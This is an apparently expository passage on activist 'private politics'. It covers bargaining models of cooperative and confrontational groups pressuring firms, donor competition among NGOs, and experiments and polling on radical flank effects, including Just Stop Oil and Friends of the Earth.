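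Soft firms have to spend more to avoid a campaign because a group has more to gain from attacking them. Campaigns take place because some of these firms decide that avoiding one is too expensive. This fits several empirical studies, cited by Baron, which found that activists choose soft targets. In his model, a campaign's success also depends on the firm's practices, so a firm that risks a campaign may still make some changes to make the campaign less likely to succeed.

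The firm in the third row offers 10 even though it has only a 50% chance of becoming a target. It can't offer half as much to reflect those odds, because a group that did target it would not accept half. Baron calls this effect leverage, and it allows a few groups to change the practices of many firms. He calls the opposing effect safety in numbers. Groups can't attack every firm, so each firm can discount the threat, as the two soft firms do.

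Two more groups would change the soft firms' decision. With twelve groups, the chance of becoming a target rises to 60 per cent, and the expected losses in the first two rows rise to 42 and 33. Both firms now prefer to forestall, and campaigns stop. Baron proves the general result that a stronger threat leads to fewer campaigns. A donor who judged groups by the campaigns they ran would conclude that the last two had achieved nothing, even though they had changed the behaviour of the softest firms in the industry.

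### Radical demands and the donors who pay for them

Suppose the groups demand a change costing 80 instead of 50. The firm with a 15 per cent chance of losing, which could previously ignore them, must now make changes costing about 13 to keep them away. The firm with a 25 per cent chance must make changes costing 40, up from 10. Baron also finds that radical groups choose harder targets than moderates do and are more expensive to forestall.

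He also finds that radicals bring about broader self-regulation. That does not necessarily follow from the illustration, because more firms will risk doing nothing when safety costs more. The firm at 25 per cent would expect to lose only 25 by doing nothing, so it stops regulating itself. In this example, radical demands lead some hard firms to start regulating themselves and some softer ones to stop, so whether self-regulation becomes broader overall depends on how many firms there are of each type.

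Even radicals find some firms too hard to attack directly. Baron describes activists campaigning instead against these firms' suppliers and distributors, as Greenpeace did when it pressed Mattel and KFC to stop buying APP's paper. A boycott can hurt a toy company even if the little-known producer of its cardboard is nearly immune. Baron says these campaigns exposed a large new set of firms to private politics.

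Donors influence all of this by deciding which groups to fund. Baron uses "scope" for the set of firms under threat, and concludes that both activists and donors have an incentive to make it as wide as possible. That incentive alone favours radicals, whose scope is wider. But in the illustration, widening the scope without adding groups weakens the threat to each firm. If the higher demand brought another twenty firms within reach of the same ten groups, the chance of becoming a target would fall to one in four. The firm at 15 per cent would then expect to lose only 10.5, and would no longer spend 13 on safety. A donor who wants to reach hard firms may therefore need to fund additional radical groups rather than just persuade existing groups to demand more.

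### Groups that reward and groups that punish

In Baron and Diermeier's model, one group makes a demand of one firm, promising a reward *r* if the firm accepts and threatening harm *h* if it refuses. A responsive firm agrees to any change that costs it no more than *r* + *h*. Other firms are recalcitrant and refuse whatever the group does. The group doesn't know which kind it faces, only the probability that the firm is responsive.

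Suppose this probability is 60 per cent, a reward costs the group *r*²/40 and harm costs it *h*²/40. The group pays for the reward only if the firm accepts, and for the harm only if it refuses. One more unit of either raises the expected change by 0.6. It raises the expected cost by 0.6 × *r*/20 for reward and 0.4 × *h*/20 for harm, so the group stops at *r* = 20 and *h* = 30. These values, and the resulting demand of 50, are the same as in the two-group example.

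| Type of group | Demand | Expected change | Expected cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only rewards | 20 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Only harms | 30 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Does both | 50 | 30 | 15 | 15 |

Each type of group produces two units of change for every unit it spends. A donor who cares only about results per dollar therefore has no reason to prefer one type, so Baron and Diermeier conclude that all three can coexist. The group that both cooperates and confronts achieves more than either specialist, but no more than the two specialists together.

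The exact tie depends on assuming that both costs rise with the square of the effort. If the cost of harm rose with the cube of the effort instead, a group that only harmed would produce three units of change per unit spent, and donors interested in results would abandon the groups that only reward. The model therefore shows only that the types can coexist.

It also gives reasons for campaigns to be mostly negative. A threat against a firm that will probably give in has a low expected cost, because the group rarely has to carry it out. If the probability that the firm is responsive rises to 80 per cent, the best reward stays at 20 but the best threat rises to 80. Rewards also make the criticised business more profitable, which can attract investment and lead to more of the conduct the group opposes. However, carrying out a threat of 80 would cost the group 160, compared with 22.5 for a threat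 of 30. Baron and Diermeier find that even a group that expects to meet the same firm repeatedly will be tempted to back down if that firm is very likely to be responsive.

### How an early concession can move a campaign

If a firm changes its practices before anyone attacks it, an activist group may treat the improvement as a new starting point and ask for more. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Baron and Diermeier show that early self-regulation can still work if the group can commit to staying away, perhaps because it has a reputation to protect, or if the change leads the group to target another firm instead.

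When several firms compete to avoid the same campaign, they are like bidders in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a group can attack one of two firms and will choose the one that has done less. A campaign would cost the first firm 30 and the second 22. The second firm will match the first's improvements only until they cost 22, because beyond that the campaign is cheaper. The first firm therefore needs to spend just over 22 to send the campaign to its rival. The group gets this change and can still campaign against the second firm. Baron and Diermeier prove that such a race leads to more total change than targeting a single firm.

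In Baron's later model, a concession can prevent a campaign instead of shifting it to another firm, because a group that has targeted a firm and found its practices acceptable does not campaign. Which model fits better depends on how easily a group can switch targets. A group whose one specialist team has spent a year working on one company may stop, while a group with a general-purpose campaign and a list of ten brands will move to the next one.

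Customers can add to the pressure on the rival. Kraft, Zheng and Erhun (2013), in *The NGO's Dilemma*, modelled two firms deciding whether to replace a chemical that might be hazardous. If only one does so, it takes some of the other's customers. In their example, many of the larger baby bottle manufacturers had no alternative ready when parents began to worry about the chemical bisphenol A. Sales of bottles without it rose fivefold at some retailers, which gave smaller firms an opening. The model has only one activist group, whose pragmatism (the weight it gives to firms' profits) can vary. They advise a more pragmatic group to target the industry directly in most markets and use the competition between firms.

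Conceding early can also backfire. Baron and Diermeier find that groups make larger demands and threats when they believe a firm is responsive. Giving in quickly reveals that a firm is responsive, so firms have a reason to appear tougher than they are. The same concession may lead one group to leave the firm alone and convince another that the firm gives in easily.

### When rivalry for donations wastes money

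In these models, a group's rivals affect it only through what they do to firms. *Goodwill bazaar* (Aldashev and Verdier, 2010), by contrast, models competition for donations among development NGOs. Each NGO divides its time between its project and fundraising, and new NGOs can enter the market. If total donations are fixed, NGOs spend more time fundraising as their number grows. An earlier version, *NGO competition and markets for charitable donations*, concluded that such a market would usually have too many NGOs. In the published version, there can be too many or too few, depending on how efficient fundraising is.

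A standard contest from economics, used here as an illustration, shows how large the waste can be. Several equal groups compete for $1 million in donations, and each group's share of the money equals its share of all spending on publicity. Let *E* be the total spent on publicity and *e* the amount that one group spends. Another dollar of publicity raises that group's income by $1 million × (*E* − *e*)/*E*², and the group stops when this falls to one dollar. With *n* equal groups, *e* is *E*/*n*, and total spending comes to

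*E* = $1 million × (*n* − 1)/*n*

| Number of groups | Each spends on publicity | Together they spend | Left for other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 4 | $187,500 | $750,000 | $250,000 |
| 10 | $90,000 | $900,000 | $100,000 |

In this model, publicity is a waste because it only moves donations from one group to another. But confrontational groups often campaign through publicity, and a banner that attracts donors may also frighten the firm. Suppose each dollar spent on publicity produces 25 cents' worth of change at a firm, and each dollar spent on other work produces a dollar's worth. If two groups together spend $500,000 on publicity and $500,000 on other work, they produce $625,000 worth of change, rather than the $500,000 they would produce if publicity had no effect on firms.

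If each group counted the change won by its own publicity as an achievement, though, publicity would in effect cost it only 75 cents on the dollar, and together the groups would spend more on it, about $667,000. That publicity would win change worth $167,000, and the remaining $333,000 would go to other work. The total is again $500,000, because the extra rivalry cancels the whole benefit. The cause does better if the groups ignore the effect of their publicity on the firm, as they might if someone else will sign the agreement. Once a dollar of publicity wins more than 50 cents' worth of change, the two groups spend all their money on it, and the total starts to rise. In the two-group model, 10 of extra campaign spending raised the harm by 15. At that rate publicity is the best use of the money, and rivalry for donors does no damage.

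The problem changes again if publicity attracts new donors. Suppose that a dollar of publicity brings in two dollars of new money, which the donors spread evenly over all the groups. The group that spent the dollar gets it all back if there are two groups, but only 50 cents if there are four. With four, no group wants to pay for publicity, although all four together would gain. Similarly, Aldashev and Verdier find that when NGOs cooperate in attracting new donors, each does less fundraising the more NGOs there are. In that case, fewer NGOs enter the market than would be best for donors and beneficiaries, probably because a new NGO attracts donors who also give to other NGOs, and its founders get none of what those donors give to the others.

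Rivalry also affects which causes groups choose. In the model in *Samaritan Bundles*, each NGO either competes in a large donation market or has a smaller one to itself, and the outcome can be inefficient. For example, suppose in the contest that donors have $1 million for campaigns against a famous brand and $200,000 for campaigns against an obscure supplier. If both groups choose the brand, each keeps $250,000 after paying for publicity. A group that took on the supplier alone would have at most $200,000, so both choose the brand. Together they have $500,000 for their work, and nobody campaigns against the supplier. If they had split up, they could have had nearly $1.2 million.

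### When groups can agree to stop competing

In the two-group contest, each group would be better off if both agreed to spend only $100,000 on publicity, because each would then have $400,000 left instead of $250,000. But if one group kept the agreement, the other could raise its spending to about $216,000 and have $468,000 left, while the group that kept the agreement would have $216,000 left.

Aldashev, Marini and Verdier (2014), in *Brothers in alms?*, studied when agreements like this hold. Each charity in their model has its own objectives, and its output is the money it has for its project multiplied by the time it has left after fundraising. One charity's fundraising can reduce or increase what another receives. In their example, a donor hears from Greenpeace, dislikes its methods and gives it nothing, but now cares more about the environment and gives to the World Wildlife Fund. This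 is a radical flank effect on donations, and it does not require the firm to do anything.

They work through a case with four identical charities. The table applies their formulas to two levels of rivalry. Under weak rivalry, a charity's fundraising effort takes from each rival one tenth of what it brings in for the charity, and under strong rivalry it takes one quarter. The table shows each charity's output multiplied by 1,000.

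| Situation | Weak rivalry | Strong rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| All four cooperate | 175 | 62.5 |
| One has left: the charity that left | 176 | 58 |
| One has left: each of the other three | 172 | 48 |
| Nobody cooperates | 170 | 40 |

When rivalry is weak, a charity gains slightly by leaving, because the other three continue to hold back on fundraising. Above a rivalry level of about 0.19 (the model allows values up to 0.33), the others increase their fundraising so much in response that the charity would lose by leaving. If one departure caused the whole agreement to collapse, a charity that left under weak rivalry would end up with 170, so it would prefer to stay. Aldashev and colleagues conclude, paradoxically, that charities make leaving safer when they honour their agreements even after somebody leaves. They also prove that full cooperation becomes stable if breaking away requires a majority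 of the members.

In Australia, the relief charity World Vision had an understanding with the Australian Council of Churches that it would not run television specials that competed with the Council's Christmas appeal. It broke the agreement in December 1984, when it broadcast a special during the Ethiopian famine. By 1989 it was the country's largest voluntary agency. By contrast, charities in Britain and the Netherlands have run joint appeals for humanitarian emergencies. In an emergency, donors already know about the problem and see the charities as doing much the same thing, so rivalry is strong and agreements are more stable.

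Applied to activists, the theory suggests that two groups with similar methods and the same donors should find it easier to agree on fundraising than a cooperative and a confrontational group would. Groups with different methods attract different people, so they take less from each other and have less to lose if an agreement fails. If each group's fundraising helps the other, both would benefit from doing more, but each prefers to let the other pay for it. In that case, no alliance in the four-charity example is stable if several members can leave together while the rest carry on. Aldashev and colleagues did not model campaigns against companies, so applying their theory to firms' critics is an inference.

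### Who gets the credit

A donor usually sees which group signed an agreement, but not what made the firm sign it. In the two-group example, the cooperative group PrivacyPlus won a change costing 50, of which 30 depended on the threat from the confrontational group Stryker. Stryker won another 30 from the other firm. Suppose donors give a group 0.25 for every unit of change they credit to it, and they credit whoever signed. PrivacyPlus then receives 12.5 and Stryker 7.5, which is less than the 10 Stryker spent on its campaign. If donors instead credited Stryker with the 30 that depended on its threat, Stryker would receive 15 and PrivacyPlus 5. When donors credit only the signer, Stryker has less to spend the following year, so its threat shrinks, and so does the next offer to PrivacyPlus.

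This argument is an inference from the models, and none of them proves it. In Baron's market, for example, firms and groups do not yet have reputations, so credit for past victories can play no part. But his results suggest that the problem is worst where confrontation is most effective. If a strong threat leads every firm to regulate itself in advance, the groups making the threat have no campaigns to show their donors and no agreements that name them.

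Firms also have a reason to credit the cooperative group. A manager who admits that a boycott forced a change signals to other activists that the company is responsive, and Baron and Diermeier show that responsive companies attract bigger demands. The manager can avoid sending that signal by announcing work with a respected partner instead.

But donors could also make the opposite mistake and credit a confrontational group for a cooperative group's work. Aldashev and colleagues quote Alex de Waal, a critic of relief agencies, who wrote that the organisation most determined to get "the highest media profile obtains the most funds". Protests tend to draw more media coverage than meetings, so a cooperative group that spent two years working out how a company could replace a supplier may lose the credit to people who spent an afternoon protesting outside the company's headquarters. The theory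 does not show which mistake donors make more often.

One remedy is a donor who funds both groups. Such a donor can care about the groups' combined results even if neither group does, and then needs to judge only which group would achieve more with the next dollar, not which deserves the credit. That is still hard to judge if the threat of a campaign has worked so well that no campaigns take place. If a foundation matches every dollar that two groups raise from the public, the prize in the publicity contest doubles to $2 million, and the groups spend $1 million competing for it instead of $500,000. A fixed grant to each group doesn't change the contest. In the model by Aldashev and colleagues, neither fixed nor matching grants affect which agreements between charities hold, so a donor who wants groups to cooperate has to do more than give them money.

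Direct transfers between groups have the most support in published models. In the two-group model, the cooperative group gains by paying for part of the other's campaign, even when each group pursues its own objectives. Aldashev and colleagues note that if charities could pay each other, full cooperation would be the only stable outcome, because those that gained from it could compensate any that were tempted to leave. Both results assume that the groups keep their agreements. A transfer also funds the confrontational group's threat without giving it public credit, so the group becomes dependent on its partner and no better known to donors.

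Joint announcements do the reverse, sharing recognition without moving any money. The model by Baron and colleagues treats such support as equivalent to funding and does not include its effect on donors. If donors split the credit for the 50 evenly, Stryker's income in the example rises from 7.5 to 13.75, enough to pay for its next campaign. But the firm sees its adviser standing next to its attacker, and may share less with that adviser afterwards. The groups also tie their reputations together. *Bad NGOs* (Burani, 2026) recounts that about 7,000 people stopped making regular donations to the aid charity Oxfam GB after a scandal, and that the British government and the European Commission suspended their funding. A group whose reputation rested on joint victories with such a partner could expect to lose some of its donors too.

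## Experiments on how groups and the public respond to a confrontational group

The bargaining model assumes that a cooperative group can see how much it gains from another group's threat, and that firms offer more when the threat grows. Baron, Neale and Rao had people play their privacy game to test how far this holds. Other researchers have had members of the public read about a radical group and then asked what they think of a moderate one. The game measures gifts and offers, while the surveys measure approval, and a group can gain one without the other.

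### Who paid for the other group's campaign

Baron and colleagues recruited their players on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Each player read a briefing and took a single role, which took 6 to 12 minutes. Each company had one panel of players, the cooperative group PrivacyPlus had one, and the confrontational group Stryker had two. One Stryker panel had to threaten both companies with the same harm, while the other could set a separate budget for each company. Of all participants, 72 per cent passed the checks on whether they had understood the game, leaving 837 players.

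The 161 PrivacyPlus players could give Stryker nothing, $10 or $20 of game money. 32 per cent gave nothing, half gave $10 and 17 per cent gave $20. Afterwards, the players said whether they had cared only about their own results or about what both groups achieved.

| Gift to Stryker | Own objectives (68 players) | Aggregate objectives (93 players) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 12% |
| $10 | 32% | 63% |
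| $20 | 7% | 25% |
| Average gift | $4.70 | $11.20 |
| Best gift in the model | $10 | $20 |

The model predicts that players with aggregate objectives will give more than the others, and they gave more than twice as much. But the average gift in each column is only about half the best gift, and just 45 of the 161 players gave the amount that matched their reported objective.

Baron and colleagues interpret a gift of nothing as a sign that the player had not noticed the externality. Players who thought that PrivacyPlus depended heavily on Stryker did give more, even after controlling for their objectives. But the questions about dependence and objectives came after the gift, so some players may have picked answers that justified their gifts. Some who gave nothing may also have understood the externality but disliked paying for an attack.

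The briefing also made the externality easier to spot than it would be in real life. It told PrivacyPlus players that their attractiveness to the companies depended on how much harm Stryker could cause, though not that a gift would raise the companies' offers. It also described them as willing to contribute. Despite these hints, nearly a third gave nothing.

The 158 Stryker players who had to treat both companies alike could ask PrivacyPlus for money, and the model predicted their requests poorly. It predicts that a Stryker with own objectives asks for nothing and one with aggregate objectives asks for $20. Players with own objectives asked for an average of $11.40, more than the $9.20 that players with aggregate objectives asked for. They might do this if they ignored the cost to PrivacyPlus.

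The pay scheme may also have influenced them. Stryker players' earnings rose with the harm, minus what the campaign spent. If that spending included the gift, players earned 25 by asking for $10, 20 by asking for nothing and 22 by asking for $20. Fifty-nine per cent asked for $10. Baron and colleagues suggest that the players with aggregate objectives saw what a gift would cost PrivacyPlus but missed what PrivacyPlus would gain from a stronger threat. If so, the group that produces the benefit may be less aware of it than the group that receives it, which would be a poor basis for the fundraising the model recommends.

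### What the companies offered

Players in the company roles made an offer at each of three levels of harm, $30, $45 and $52. The basic model predicts offers of $50, $65 and $72, and the average offers were $8 to $14 lower. So when the harm rose by $22, from the lowest level to the highest, the average offer rose by between $16 and $28.

The design favoured the model, so this result is weaker support than it looks. The same players saw the three threats in rising order, and Baron and colleagues excluded anyone who lowered an offer when the harm went up. After that exclusion, even players who answered at random would seem to respond to threats.

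The players never met, so Baron and colleagues calculated average offers by simulation. They drew one player from each role at random, combined their choices to play out the game, and repeated this 120,000 times. When PrivacyPlus chose the gift, the threatened harm averaged about $41. Adcom, the company with a basic privacy policy, offered $49 on average, and its rival Tracker offered $51. PrivacyPlus's endorsement was worth only $20 to either company, so PrivacyPlus obtained that $20 plus an amount equal to 70 to 75 per cent of the threatened harm. In the basic model, it obtains the $20 plus the full amount of the harm.

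Baron and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to uncertainty about which company PrivacyPlus favoured. They also consider a simpler explanation, that cautious players may bid low because a winning company must pay its full offer, while a losing company suffers the same harm however little it offered. They reject this as a full account because it doesn't explain why Adcom offered less than Tracker or why PrivacyPlus players liked Adcom so much.

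PrivacyPlus players strongly favoured Adcom. A computer had drawn both companies' offers at random from the same distribution, yet 69 per cent of players chose Adcom. The value of Adcom's existing policy does not fully explain this preference. Even when Adcom's offer was lower by more than that policy was worth, 53 per cent still chose it, although their own pay depended on the offer they accepted. Players who expected to get a strong policy from their chosen company were more likely to pick Adcom, so some of them may have seen it as the company that would keep its word. The printed briefing also lists Adcom first among the choices, which may also have helped it.

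Stryker players favoured Adcom too. Those who could set a separate budget for each company spent about $12 on a campaign against Adcom and $21 on one against Tracker. Their spending against Tracker was about the same as that of players who had to treat both companies alike, so they were going easy on Adcom rather than punishing Tracker. In the model, a Stryker who is free to choose spends nothing against one company, but only about one in six of these players did that.

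With equal threats, Adcom offered about $2 less than Tracker. When Stryker players set separate budgets of at least $10, the gap widened to about $8, as the model's offer equations imply.

These averages give a rough idea of what self-regulation was worth. With equal threats, when only PrivacyPlus could show favour, Adcom would expect to lose about $33 and Tracker about $38. With separate budgets, when Stryker could show favour as well, the losses are about $29 and $40. Being the favoured company was therefore worth around $5 in the first case and $11 in the second, for a policy that had cost Adcom $10. This compares Adcom's losses with Tracker's, not with what Adcom would have lost without a policy, but it is consistent with the model's prediction that self-regulation pays for itself only if the likely attackers notice it.

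### Why extremeness hardly mattered in the game

PrivacyPlus and Stryker players also rated how extreme each group's tactics were. Ratings of Stryker had no significant effect on gifts, choice of partner or Stryker's budgets. If the contrast effect were at work, people should have dealt with PrivacyPlus differently when Stryker seemed more extreme.

The only clear effect was that Stryker players with separate budgets spent more against Tracker the more moderate they thought PrivacyPlus, the cooperative group, was. Baron and colleagues suggest that these players expected a moderate partner to get too little from Tracker and made up for it with a stronger threat.

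It isn't surprising that appearances counted for so little. The company players had a table showing what they would earn from every pair of offers, and a $30 loss was the same however extreme the group that inflicted it seemed. Everyone also read the same description of Stryker, so the ratings differed only because people judged it differently. A proper test of the contrast effect would have randomly assigned players to read a mild or an alarming description, while holding the harm constant. The result shows that people who can see the payoffs mostly follow them. Managers usually have to guess the payoffs, and they may well use a group's reputation to do so.

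Players had little money at stake. At the exchange rate in the PrivacyPlus briefing, $67 of game money was worth one real dollar, so according to the model, the best gift would have raised a player's pay by about 7 cents. Most players earned between $1.00 and $1.50. Nobody could retaliate, learn from an earlier round or walk away from the talks, as a real company might if it discovered that its adviser had paid for the campaign against it.

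Baron and colleagues expect professionals to be more aware of the externality than their players were, because people learn from experience. That seems right for organisations that have been through many campaigns. But unlike the anonymous players, professionals also have donors, lawyers and reputations, all of which give them reasons not to pay for an attack. Real groups could therefore give more or less than the average gift in the game.

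### Radical tactics and support for moderates

Simpson and colleagues randomised how radical a group looked. In each of their two experiments, participants first read about one activist group, whose tactics and demands the researchers varied separately. They then read about a second, moderate group, described the same way to everyone, so any difference in support for it must come from what they read about the first.

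The animal-rights experiment had 1,116 American participants, recruited as an equal mix of Republicans, Democrats and independents. The climate experiment had 1,656. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged oil companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

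| First group | Support for the moderate animal group (1 to 7) | Support for the moderate climate group (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate tactics, moderate demands | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical tactics, moderate demands | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Moderate tactics, radical demands | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical tactics, radical demands | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment, averaged over both kinds of demand. Radical demands did not significantly change support in either experiment. In both, radical tactics raised support most when the radical group's demands were moderate, but this pattern could be due to chance.

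Both gains are about 0.14 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. If one person were picked at random from those who read about radical tactics and another from those who read about moderate tactics, the first would be the stronger supporter of the moderate group about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the tactics had no effect. In the climate experiment, people also became slightly more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its event, by about 4 points out of 100.

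In the animal experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by almost one point on a seven-point scale, about four times what the moderates gained. Simpson and colleagues found no sign that radical tactics reduced support for the wider cause, such as willingness to eat less meat or support for climate policies. Participants' political party also made no difference.

The researchers explain the gain in support as a contrast effect. After reading about radical tactics, participants saw the moderate group as less radical and felt more in common with it. The statistics are consistent with this explanation, but the researchers randomised only which tactics participants read about, so people may have said that they identified with the moderates because they already supported them. The climate experiment also found slight evidence of guilt by association. Participants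 who read about radical tactics expected other people to support the moderates more, and when the analysis controlled for that expectation, the remaining effect of the tactics on support was negative.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design made the contrast between the two groups easy to see. Participants read about both groups within minutes, whereas a newspaper reader may hear about them weeks apart and remember only that environmentalists threw stones. The design also compared a moderate group presented alongside a radical group with one presented alongside another moderate group, so it can't show whether the moderates would do better with no other group around.

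Another problem with applying these results to companies is that neither moderate group was cooperative like PrivacyPlus. The animal group's tactics were moderate, but it put pressure on firms rather than offering to work with them, organising demonstrations outside factory farms and the headquarters of meat producers. The climate group lobbied governments and trained local communities. The experiments therefore show how the public compares two sets of campaigners, without testing how it judges a group that advises companies.

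### Replications and null results

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, ran two similar experiments and got different results. In the first, 485 British participants read an invented news story about students protesting against a university's decision to serve less sustainable food. In the two versions that test the effect on moderates, the larger group, PlanetVeg, was peaceful. The smaller group, SuperGreens, either collected signatures peacefully or harassed people who would not sign, at a demonstration where a security guard was injured. Support for PlanetVeg was 4.12 out of 7 when SuperGreens was violent, compared with 3.36 when it was peaceful. The difference is half a standard deviation, more than three times the effect in Simpson and colleagues' experiments.

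The second experiment, with 455 Americans and a story about fracking, mainly found the opposite effect. The radicals lost support when they appeared beside a peaceful group instead of another violent one, but the moderates did not clearly gain. People who already sympathised with the cause reacted most strongly, which matters to a movement because they are the most likely to donate.

Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the first of these experiments with 127 Americans and found almost no effect. Support for PlanetVeg differed by 0.03 standard deviations between the two versions, although readers clearly noticed that SuperGreens had become violent. Kane points out that the new sample was small and had fewer women and fewer conservatives than the original.

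A sample of that size leaves a margin of error of roughly 0.35 of a standard deviation either way. The failed replication is therefore a reason to distrust the largest estimate, 0.50, but it is quite compatible with the 0.14 that Simpson and colleagues found. An experiment needs around 1,600 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small, so the replication provides little evidence about whether a small effect exists.

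*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, tested how people respond to reading about actions such as blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure. Those who read about these actions were no more supportive of a more moderate climate group than people in a control condition. They were also less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax, and these declines were larger when the protest was more extreme.

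Other studies have not found that confrontation harms the wider cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded and spray-painted property. The confrontational tactics could turn people against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that they reduced support for climate action or the wider movement. In a survey experiment by Joly, at the Freie Universität Berlin, people disliked mass obstruction, but it had no significant effect on their support for the activists' goals.

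All of these studies find that radical tactics tend to hurt the group that uses them, but their results differ on whether the cause also suffers. Moderate groups gain little, if anything.

Simpson and colleagues expected a moderate group to gain more if it openly dissociated itself from the radicals, and to gain less, or even lose, if opponents persuaded the public that the two were really the same. *They're going too far*, a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists won more public support when they actively distanced themselves from radical ones, which supports the first prediction.

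This conflicts with the bargaining model, in which the cooperative group does best by strengthening the confrontational one. A joint press conference makes the confrontational group a stronger threat to the firm, but the cooperative group loses the benefit of keeping its distance. Secret funding can strengthen the threat and preserve that distance, but its discovery would be worse than open support, because the public would learn that the cooperative group had funded actions it condemned.

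### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

The effect of real groups on public opinion is harder to study, because researchers cannot assign a country to have a radical movement. In *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling*, Ozden and Ostarek (2023) surveyed people before and after a planned protest to test whether a radical group increases support for a moderate one. Ostarek and colleagues published an article on the survey in 2024. The radical group was Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted an end to new oil and gas licences, and the moderate group was Friends of the Earth. Between 7 and 11 November 2022, Just Stop Oil members climbed gantries over the M25 motorway around London and stopped traffic.

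Social Change Lab, which ran the study, had the polling company YouGov survey a nationally representative sample of 1,741 people on 4 November, and 1,415 of them again after the blockade. The share who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew most also tended to warm most to Friends of the Earth. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support and 0.14 points more identification with the group, and both links are unlikely to be due to chance.

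The blockade can explain only about a third of the 0.06-point rise in average support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, and multiplying that by 0.09 gives an increase in support of about 0.02 points. The United Nations climate conference COP27, which opened on 6 November, may explain some of the rest.

COP27 could also explain the link itself, if people who followed the climate news that week heard more about Just Stop Oil and grew fonder of environmental groups in general. Social Change Lab argues that such people should also have become more supportive of climate policies. However, growing awareness of Just Stop Oil had no significant link with support for climate policies, and the estimate was slightly negative. This argument is good but not conclusive, since a person can warm to a familiar charity without changing their mind about a climate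 tax.

The measure of awareness is also shaky. After the protest, 92 per cent of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, but in the same survey about 60 per cent claimed to have heard of an organisation that did not exist. Comparing each person's answers over time corrects for people who exaggerate consistently, but not for people who become keener to appear well informed. The questionnaire also described the two groups side by side, which may have produced some of the contrast it was meant to detect.

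Even taken at face value, the gain was only in attitudes. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not linked to willingness to sign a petition for Friends of the Earth, donate to it or attend its events. Willingness to act did rise in the climate experiment by Simpson and colleagues, but it was measured just after participants had read about stone-throwing.

Some results also suggested that the protest divided people. People who knew more about Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policies more if they felt close to Friends of the Earth, and less if they felt little in common with it. This pattern was clear when Social Change Lab compared different people, but too weak to rule out chance when it tracked changes in the same people. The differences between people may have another explanation, since those who dislike climate policies may pay more attention to a group that annoys them.

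### What radical demands do on their own

Simpson and colleagues found that radical demands barely help moderates. Espinosa and Treich tested how such demands affect the people who make them, using two messages about farm animals in France. Each participant in the treatment groups read either a welfarist message, in favour of better farms and less meat, or an abolitionist one, in favour of ending all use of animals. The messages had appeared online under the names of real French organisations. They contained the same information and differed only in their recommendations, so the experiment did not test tactics.

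Before the sessions, participants completed an online questionnaire about their diet and how far they agreed with ten common justifications for eating meat, such as that it is natural or necessary. They answered the questions about meat again after reading the message. They could then give money to an animal-protection organisation, sign a petition against intensive farming, sign another in favour of vegetarian food, and subscribe to a newsletter about plant-based diets. Espinosa and Treich combined these four actions into a single measure.

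The welfarist and abolitionist messages both weakened people's justifications for eating meat. The welfarist message had no significant effect on people's actions, and the abolitionist one may have led them to do less, which Espinosa and Treich call a potential backlash.

They explain this with two opposing effects. A message that changes people's beliefs should make them more willing to act, and the estimates suggest that it did. But people also resent being told how to behave (reactance), and this more than cancelled the effect of the new beliefs. In their theory, stronger demands can also do worse because someone who likes meat has more to lose by accepting a message that calls for giving it up altogether, and so has more reason to ignore it. The study measured actions taken within the same session, so it would have missed slower changes in diet.

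Because each participant read at most one message, the experiment can't show whether an abolitionist message makes people more receptive to a welfarist one afterwards, as a radical flank effect would require. It does distinguish accepting a group's argument from signing its petition, which surveys often treat as the same thing. Readers can accept the argument and still decline to sign, and a moderate group that gains approval because of a radical group may not gain signatures or money.

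### From approval to concessions

None of the surveys tested whether managers would concede anything. Simpson and colleagues chose to study public support because it can lead to new laws, and they note that movements also win changes by putting direct pressure on institutions. A company under direct pressure cares about what a campaign costs it, so public approval of the moderates matters to it only if that approval changes what customers buy, what governments are likely to require or what an endorsement is worth.

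The bargaining model can show roughly how large the last of these is. In the running example, the endorsement accounts for 20 of the winning offer of 50. Suppose its value rises by about 5.5 per cent, as support for the moderate group did in the climate experiment. The endorsement is then worth 21.1, and the offer rises to 51.1. Giving the confrontational group another 10 to spend raises the offer to 65. The proportional rise in the endorsement's value is only a guess, but the contrast effect would have to be more than ten times as strong to match the effect of a better-funded threat.

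A campaign can also improve public opinion of a moderate group while putting little pressure on companies. Blocking the M25 delayed thousands of drivers and may have improved opinions of Friends of the Earth, but it did little direct harm to any oil company. Just Stop Oil's earlier campaign, in April 2022, blockaded oil depots. Social Change Lab's polling on that campaign found no fall in support for climate policies. It also found a change in people's willingness to act, which the motorway survey did not. Blocking a depot interferes directly with an oil company's business, so the depot campaign was more likely to give the company a reason to negotiate.

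## Statistical studies of firms facing moderate and radical tactics together

Researchers have to follow real disputes over many years to find out whether firms lose or concede more when moderate and radical tactics coincide, because polls and experiments only record what people think of activists. The most detailed study of this kind is Grandy and Hiatt's analysis of opposition to American hydroelectric plants between 1987 and 2019. A regulator, rather than the firm, makes the decision in these disputes.

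### Opposition to hydroelectric plants

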